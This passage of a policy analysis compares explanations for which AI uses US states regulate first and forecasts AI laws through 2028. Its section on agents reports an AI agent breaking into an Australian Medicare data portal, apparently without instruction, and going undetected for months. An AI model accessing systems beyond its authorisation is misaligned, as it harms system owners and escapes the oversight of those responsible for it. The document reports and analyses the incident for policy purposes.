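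Pairing each of the four domains that had no industry opponent with each of the six that had one gives 24 pairs. Automated vehicles came first in all six of their pairs. The two kinds of deepfake each came first in five and came second only to police face recognition. Therapy chatbots came second to police face recognition and companion chatbots, and their other four pairs are undecided. The domain without an industry opponent therefore came first in 16 of the 20 decided pairs, or 80 per cent.

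| Feature | Pairs | Won, by date of the tenth state | Won, by years from first law to tenth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No industry opponent | 24 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Named victim | 16 | 11 of 16 (69%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| Mainly child victims | 9 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Existing regulator | 25 | 8 of 19 (42%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |

The date of the tenth state favours old technologies. Self-driving cars reached ten states before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots could not have got there first. The last column therefore uses the years from a domain's first law to its tenth state. That took about six years for cars, five for election deepfakes, four for sexual deepfakes and three for face recognition. Companion chatbots took about one, as *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states by June 2026. The column leaves out pairs for which it is too early to know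 which domain was faster.

The ranking nearly reverses on this measure. Uses without an industry opponent were regulated early, but their laws spread slowly. Laws on uses with named victims spread fast once one state had acted. The organised-interest view therefore fits the order in which domains reached ten states, and the visible-victim view fits how fast the laws spread.

The result for speed depends heavily on companion chatbots, which account for eight of the twelve wins for named victims and all nine for children. Legislatures also pass AI laws of every kind faster now than they did in 2011, so a new domain has an advantage whatever its features. Newness can't be the whole reason companion chatbot laws spread quickly, because laws on therapy chatbots and frontier models, which are just as new, have spread more slowly.

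Richards and colleagues offer some separate support for the importance of opponents. In 9.4 per cent of the database's incidents, nobody knows who built or used the system, and most of these involve deepfakes. Such cases made up 29 per cent of the 48 incidents with recorded public responses, and they produced the strongest demands for legislation. In one, fake nude pictures of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated in 2023. Parents, the school, the police and the local council all responded, although the police had not recovered any of the pictures. If nobody can identify a company involved, no company has a reason to lobby against a law. But victims may also turn to legislators because they have nobody to sue, which would be a different explanation.

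### How far the results move

Two of the codes are especially doubtful. One is the "no" for named victims given to therapy chatbots, because Sewell Setzer was talking to a companion character rather than a therapy chatbot. But CNN's Griesser reports that the rules on therapy chatbots followed accounts of bots giving dangerous advice, and one bot, on an eating disorder helpline, had told people to diet. Changing that code to "yes" lowers the share for named victims from 69 to 53 per cent, which is close to a coin toss.

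Police face recognition is marked "no" for having an existing regulator because no agency licensed the way police identify suspects. But San Francisco has a police commission that sets policy for its officers. Counting it and similar bodies elsewhere raises the share for existing regulators from 42 to 61 per cent. Neither change affects the top score of 80 per cent, but together they reverse the order of the other two explanations.

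The children column is weaker still. Only companion chatbots have a "yes", so the column only shows where that domain stands. Sexual deepfakes could reasonably be a second "yes", since schoolgirls became frequent victims, though the first well-known victims were adults. The column would then match the one for named victims, and the test couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

Chance could also produce a score as high as 80 per cent. Of the 210 ways to pick four domains out of ten, 25 would score at least that well, or about one in eight. With four features tested, it is not very surprising that one of them reached that score.

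The ten domains aren't independent either. The same legislators vote on many of them, states copy each other's texts, and the two kinds of deepfake are nearly one case. Whoever assigns the codes already knows the dates, so they may lean toward the expected answer in doubtful cases. All ten domains, like the historical cases, got at least one law, so they can't show what keeps a use unregulated. An industry may also stay quiet because a bill is weak, in which case the lack of opposition is a result of what the law contains.

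### The same features in older technologies

A rougher version of the test uses the nine historical technologies and measures the years from wide use to the first binding rule. Where a technology has two rules, the table shows the shorter lag. It uses federal rules for steamboats and aircraft, and a widely reported accident replaces the "named victim".

| Technology | Lag in years | Reported accident | Existing regulator | Mainly child victims | No industry opponent |
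|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile mills | 31 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steamboats | 31 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Aircraft | 12 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ship radio | 9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Antitoxins and vaccines | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cars on the road | 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gene splicing | 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Films | 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Internet content | 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

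Leaving out ties, technologies without an industry opponent were regulated sooner in 12 of 17 pairs (71 per cent), and those whose victims were mainly children in 13 of 19 (68 per cent). The explanation based on reported accidents fit only 3 of 19 pairs, and the one based on existing regulators fit none of 14.

Accidents score low partly because the lag includes the years before the accident happened, which puts rules that followed a disaster at a disadvantage to rules that followed a fear. The low score still counts against the claim that accidents bring the earliest rules, since the rules on films and internet content came fastest, and no accident prompted them.

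The score for regulators is weaker evidence than it seems. Only films and the internet lacked a regulator, and they were the quickest cases, but by just one year over cars and gene splicing. The starting dates are too rough for a one-year difference to be meaningful.

The lead for technologies without an industry opponent also depends on how one case is counted. Online companies challenged the decency law in court after it passed, and counting them as opponents cuts the share to 10 of 20 pairs. Child victims would then be the only feature that wins clearly more than half its pairs, mainly because of films and the internet, where lawmakers feared what children might see.

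## Which AI uses are likely to be regulated next

Writing down forecasts before the laws exist and checking them later is a fairer test of the four explanations than coding past cases. A 2018 survey that ranked AI problems shows how hard it is to predict what lawmakers will take up.

### What worried Americans in 2018

In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 about 13 problems with AI. Each person rated five of them, picked at random, on how likely each was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it carefully. Every problem's average importance rating fell between "somewhat" and "very" important, so the likelihood ratings distinguish the problems better.

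| Rating in 2018 | Problem | American rules by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Data privacy | Broad privacy laws in at least nineteen states, mostly not labelled as AI laws |
| | AI-assisted cyber attacks | General hacking laws only |
| | Surveillance | Limits on police face recognition in about ten states |
| | Fake and harmful content online | Deepfake laws in more than half the states, and a federal one on sexual images |
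| About 7 per cent less likely | Safety of driverless cars | Ten states by 2017 |
| | Biased hiring software | About seven states |
| | Errors in diagnosing disease | Federal approval of medical software, older than the survey |
| | AI acting against human values | Frontier-model laws in three states |
| | Arms race with China | None |
| | Job losses | None that guarantees a living |
| Another 5 per cent less likely | Bias in criminal justice | Idaho's 2019 law on bail software |
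| | Failures that kill a tenth of humanity | Frontier-model laws in three states |
| Not grouped | Autonomous weapons | No ban |

The ranking predicted later laws fairly well. By 2026, about ten or more states had laws on three of the top four problems, but on only one of the six in the middle group, and that one had reached this level before the survey. News coverage may partly explain this, since Zhang and Dafoe note that the media had widely covered the top four problems, and legislators read the same news.

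More importantly, none of the 13 descriptions on the list mentions children, companion chatbots or sexual images. Zhang and Dafoe wrote the list, and the people they surveyed could not add to it. Sexual deepfakes fit loosely under harmful content, but companion chatbots fit nowhere, and laws on them spread faster than any others. Hardly anyone used such chatbots in 2018, so Zhang and Dafoe are not to blame for the omission. But a forecast made in 2026 probably has a similar gap.

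The survey also found that 26 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41 per cent for technology companies. States regulated AI despite low trust in government.

### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. As of 25 November, Congress had three weeks of work left, and its top priority was funding the government (Hagen 2026, *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck*). Most of the bills below will therefore have to start again.

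The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act is the bill that has got furthest. The House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It would make online platforms adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and offer parental controls, including for AI chatbots. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee that wrote it, secured a change that would let states pass stricter laws.

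The Senate's rival to the House package is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would give social media platforms a duty of care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that a committee voted unanimously in August to send it to the floor. The committee approved four child-safety proposals that day, including KOSA and some on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* adds that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Just before the election recess, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected, which was enough to block the request. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) describes the duty of care as a red line for members of both chambers.

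Members have also introduced several bills on chatbots alone:

- Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) covers the SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced in June.
- Senators Kim and Husted, also from different parties, want parental safeguards and a ban on chatbots that engage in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).
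- Representative Becca Balint's Addictive Design Act would keep minors away from chatbots with features such as avatars, typing bubbles, memory of earlier conversations and chats longer than two hours. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $5,000 for each affected minor.

Opposition comes from several sides. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), written for the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose argues that age checks and blanket bans have already failed on social media, and favors transparency and parental controls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes another bill, the CHATBOT Act, for the reason given in the title of Mullin's critique, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026). Mullin also warned that the KIDS Act would push platforms to collect proof of age, because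 they are liable for users they "know" to be minors. By contrast, the law professor Mary Graw Leary said the House bill would shield social media companies that families are suing.

In June the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a separate bill on adults' likenesses, which would make platforms remove unlicensed AI copies of people, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Performers and record labels stand to gain from such a law, as they did in Tennessee, so the bill is a good federal test of the view that organised interests decide which AI uses are regulated first.

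### Chatbots and minors, worked through

The forecast is that by 31 December 2028 a federal statute will set duties or limits for companies offering AI chatbots to users under a stated age. A single clause on parental controls, like the one in the KIDS Act, would be enough to fulfill the forecast, but a duty of care for social media that doesn't cover chatbots would not.

Before companion chatbots, four uses of AI had each become the subject of ten state laws: automated vehicles, police face recognition, sexual deepfakes and election deepfakes. Within about two years of the tenth law, Congress had legislated on one of them, sexual deepfakes. This gives a starting estimate of 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3, that Congress will follow the states.

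A different count gives the same figure. Four bills on AI or children's online safety passed one chamber and then lapsed: the self-driving bill of 2017, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, KOSA (which the Senate passed by 91 to 3 in 2024) and the bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Only the TAKE IT DOWN Act has since become law. Both counts are very small, and the second includes only bills well known enough to be remembered.

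Three things about chatbots then change the odds.

1. Both chambers have already moved. Bills on face recognition and election deepfakes never got that far. This doubles the odds.
2. The target is easy to hit. A short clause can travel inside a spending bill or a larger AI package, and the White House has said that it wants child-safety laws left alone. This multiplies the odds by 1.5.
3. The two chambers disagree about the duty of care, and KOSA has been before Congress since 2022 without becoming law. This multiplies them by 0.7.

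The result is 1/3 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.7, or a probability of 41 per cent, rounded to 40.

The multipliers are judgements, and other reasonable choices would change the estimate. If the multiplier for the deadlock is 0.4 instead of 0.7, the estimate falls to 29 per cent. Another starting point is the two uses on which a chamber had passed a bill, cars and sexual deepfakes. Congress legislated on one of them, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. Leaving out the doubling, which would count the same fact twice, then gives 51 per cent. This method can't narrow the estimate much further than 30 to 50 per cent.

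The election has no multiplier because it could make passage more or less likely. Democratic senators such as Maria Cantwell have led the opposition to the House bill, but a Democrat negotiated its final text. The effect of the state laws is also unclear. They take some pressure off Congress, since many children will be covered anyway, but they also give companies a reason to want one national rule.

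In California, Adam's Law appears to have replaced the ballot measure on children and AI that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had agreed to back. The credible threat of a ballot vote may have helped both sides settle. Congress faces no such threat, because the United States has no national ballot measures.

States will continue to regulate in the meantime. Michigan's SB 760 has passed one chamber and would let both individuals and the attorney general sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker. New York's ban on unsafe features passed unanimously, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

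### Forecasts for the end of 2028

The table gives the author's own estimate of the probability that each event happens by 31 December 2028. State counts include laws already passed and leave out the District of Columbia. A law still counts if a court has blocked it, but not if the legislature has repealed it. Where trackers disagree, the count follows the text of the statute. The last column assumes that in 2027 Congress passes a broad override of state AI laws that exempts child safety, as most recent proposals do.

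| Use of AI | Event | Probability | With a broad override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and minors | A federal statute sets duties or limits toward users under a stated age | 40% | 65% |
| Therapy | Ten states ban AI from providing therapy without a licensed professional | 65% | 50% |
| Prescribing | A state other than Utah lets AI issue or renew drug prescriptions without a clinician approving each one first | 55% | 55% |
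| Schools | Five states limit pupils' use of generative AI by age or grade, through a statute or regulation | 45% | 45% |
| Toys | Three states besides California ban or suspend sales of children's toys with AI chatbots | 60% | 50% |
| Hiring | Ten states have a law on AI in hiring | 45% | 10% |
| Dismissal | A state other than California bars private employers from dismissing people solely on an automated system's output | 55% | 15% |
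| Personalised prices | Five states ban or limit prices set from a shopper's personal data, beyond requiring disclosure | 40% | 15% |
| Frontier models | A federal statute makes developers assess or limit catastrophic risks | 40% | 90% |
| Agents, United States | Congress or a state makes companies prevent or report break-ins by their own AI agents | 55% | 60% |
| Agents, Australia | A binding national rule does the same | 50% | 50% |
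| Copies of voice and likeness | A federal statute gives people rights over AI copies of themselves, beyond sexual images | 35% | 45% |
| Override | A federal statute bars states from enforcing stricter rules on AI companies | 35% | Certain |
| Something new | Ten states regulate a use that no state regulated on 5 December 2026 | 10% | 5% |

The last row is included because of the 2018 survey. Of the ten American domains, only companion chatbots went from their first law to laws in ten states within two years, and a new use would also need time to get its first law.

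The four explanations disagree about most of these uses. In the next table, "early" means that the explanation predicts a rule soon.

| Use of AI | Visible victims | Existing regulators | Children | Organised interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and minors (federal) | Early | Late | Early | Late |
| Therapy and prescribing | Unclear | Early | Late | Early for therapy |
| Schools | Late | Early | Early | Unclear |
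| Toys | Late | Unclear | Early | Early |
| Hiring and dismissal | Late | Early | Late | Late for hiring |
| Personalised prices | Late | Late | Late | Late |
| Frontier models | Late | Late | Late | Early |
| Agents | Unclear | Late | Late | Unclear |

Toys and therapy have the highest probabilities of regulation, and neither has an industry strong enough to stop a law in most states. The probabilities are based more on the record of each use than on any of the four explanations, because the scores in the pair test came from only ten cases.

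### Therapy, schools and toys

Two states banned therapy by AI in 2025, and four more did so in the first half of 2026. Another four a year would make fourteen by the end of 2028, so at least ten looks likely. The probability is only 65 per cent because the states where a ban was easiest to pass have probably already acted, and others may prefer Utah's disclosure rules. States with few therapists may also hesitate.

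Unlike the other rules forecast in this section, a new rule on AI prescribing would permit the practice. Utah has shown that a state AI office can waive licensing law for a trial, and other states can copy the agreement. The main obstacle is opposition from doctors' organisations, and a serious error in one of Utah's pilots could also stop other states from following.

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all pupils, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These rules are binding only in a narrow sense, because a district can discipline pupils and refuse to buy software but can't fine a company.

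U.S. state education departments have so far mostly given advice on AI. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, collected guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico, starting with Oregon's in August 2023. Nearly all of the documents discuss privacy and cheating, but 86 per cent also present AI as something pupils urgently need for future jobs, which is hard to reconcile with a ban. Tennessee and Ohio require districts to adopt an AI policy, though each district can decide what the policy allows.

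Even so, there are two reasons to expect quick change. The first is that education departments readily copy each other. Memon and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the documents cite one nonprofit, TeachAI, that some reproduce its model text almost word for word, and that a state's party leaning had no relationship to its priorities. The second is the close precedent of mobile phones. Florida passed the first statewide restriction on phones in class in 2023, and about two years later more than half the states had one. But AI has far more defenders in the classroom than phones did, including teachers. In surveys that Memon and colleagues cite, 59 per cent of educators used AI for their work, and only 18 per cent had received formal guidance from administrators.

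California's four-year moratorium on AI toys is the only outright state ban so far. The industry is small, and a legislator can explain the danger in one sentence. In November 2025, testers at the consumer group US PIRG got an AI teddy bear to talk about sex and how to light matches, and its maker temporarily suspended sales. No child is known to have been hurt, so further bans would support the view that lawmakers act first where children are at risk, rather than where people have already been harmed. However, large toy makers may start selling AI toys before 2028 and lobby for a licence or a safety test instead of a ban.

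### Work, prices and frontier models

About seven states have regulated AI in hiring after seven years of trying, and reaching ten would take only a slightly faster pace. Colorado's 2026 law gives other states a model that business groups dislike less than audits. The 45 per cent forecast looks low because a law requiring only notice would count, but neither pressure from victims nor concern about children is making the subject a priority for any legislature.

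New rules on AI monitoring at work would build on older laws. Connecticut, Delaware and New York already require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring, whether or not the software uses AI. The next step is limiting what employers may do with the results, as California did in September 2026 with its rule on dismissals. Unions support such laws and have real influence in a few states, and the forecast holds if just one of those states passes one. Senators proposed a federal "No Robot Bosses Act" in 2023, but Congress has not passed it.

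All four explanations predict that personalised pricing will not be regulated soon, because shoppers cannot see that a neighbour paid less, no agency licenses prices, the victims are mostly adults, and retailers are well organised. The National Retail Federation sued to block New York's disclosure law and lost in October 2025. The probability that five states will act is still 40 per cent, because the cost of groceries worries almost every voter, which none of the four explanations takes into account. If five states do act, ordinary electoral politics will have predicted it better than the four explanations.

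The most active federal talks are about frontier models. In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they had not published any text.

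The power to block a release goes beyond anything in the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Even the weaker release bans in California's and New York's first bills did not survive. The chance that such a power becomes federal law by the end of 2028 is perhaps 15 per cent. The chance of any federal duty is higher, at 40 per cent, because the largest developers want one national law and may accept duties to get it. The main difficulty is finding committee time. Cruz cancelled a session on the subject before the August recess to work on child safety, and time will be just as scarce in 2027.

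### Agents that break into computer systems

An AI agent carries out a task by itself, for example by running code or using websites. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. According to the magazine Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was again planning tighter rules.

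How AI agents that break into computers will be regulated is harder to forecast than for any other use here, partly because existing law covers them only partially. Hacking laws in Australia and the United States punish people who knowingly enter a computer without permission. If nobody told the agent to break in, there may be no person with the intent needed for a conviction. Civil law covers these cases somewhat better. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending a lawsuit by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But someone has to notice the damage before suing, and a breach with minor effects may not cause enough harm to sue over.

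The frontier laws don't clearly help either. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, but its definition mostly covers events that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A break-in at a health portal with no injuries would probably fall outside it, and any report would go to California, not to the government whose system the agent had entered.

The Medicare breach had no named individual victim and no child as its main victim, and no regulator was responsible for agents. It also fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly, since officials learned of it about three months late. These features suggest a slow response. But the state was the victim, which gives it a strong reason to protect its own computers. Governments were slow to restrict themselves after the Dutch benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt, in which they had caused the harm.

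Australia's record supports both expectations. Parliament was quick to ban under-16s from social media, but the government was slow to act on Robodebt. An election due in 2028 leaves less time to act. The estimate is 50 per cent partly because the outcome is so uncertain.

The forecast for the United States is slightly higher because Congress or any one of the fifty state legislatures could fulfil it by passing a law. The easiest way is a small amendment, like Virginia's on sexual deepfakes. For example, California could add unauthorised access by a company's own agent to the incidents that SB 53 already requires developers to report. Opposition would depend on whom the rule binds. A reporting duty for a few large developers would face little resistance, but the employers and banks that fought Colorado's act would also fight liability for every business that uses an agent.

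A more damaging break-in would change these numbers more than anything else in the table. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, the probability that some American legislature acts by the end of 2028 would be above 90 per cent. The content of the law is less certain. As with thalidomide, the alarm might mainly help pass whatever bill is already pending, and in 2027 the pending bills will mostly concern catastrophic risk and children.

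### If Congress overrides state laws

An override would affect laws on AI in hiring most, because negotiators have never offered to exempt laws against biased decisions. It would probably block laws on dismissal and prices too. The forecasts for them stay above zero because some states would act before the override took effect.

School rules would hardly change, because a state that limits AI in its own classrooms is running its schools, not regulating a company. The effect on therapy laws is less clear. Illinois could argue that its law is an ordinary licensing rule, and a court might agree, but a company could reply that the law singles out AI. Toy laws would probably fall under a child-safety exemption, though the wording would matter and the legal doubt might discourage some states.

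An override of state law raises the chance of a federal rule for chatbots and frontier models. The Senate rejected the 2025 ban on state enforcement, which offered no federal protections in return. An override that passes the Senate will therefore very likely impose duties on developers, and perhaps include provisions on children to win over the members who object most. The KIDS Act shows that Congress can also regulate without an override, by setting a minimum standard that states may exceed.

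The length of an override matters too. If Congress passed the three-year House proposal in mid-2027, states could start enforcing hiring laws again in 2030, after every forecast here has closed.
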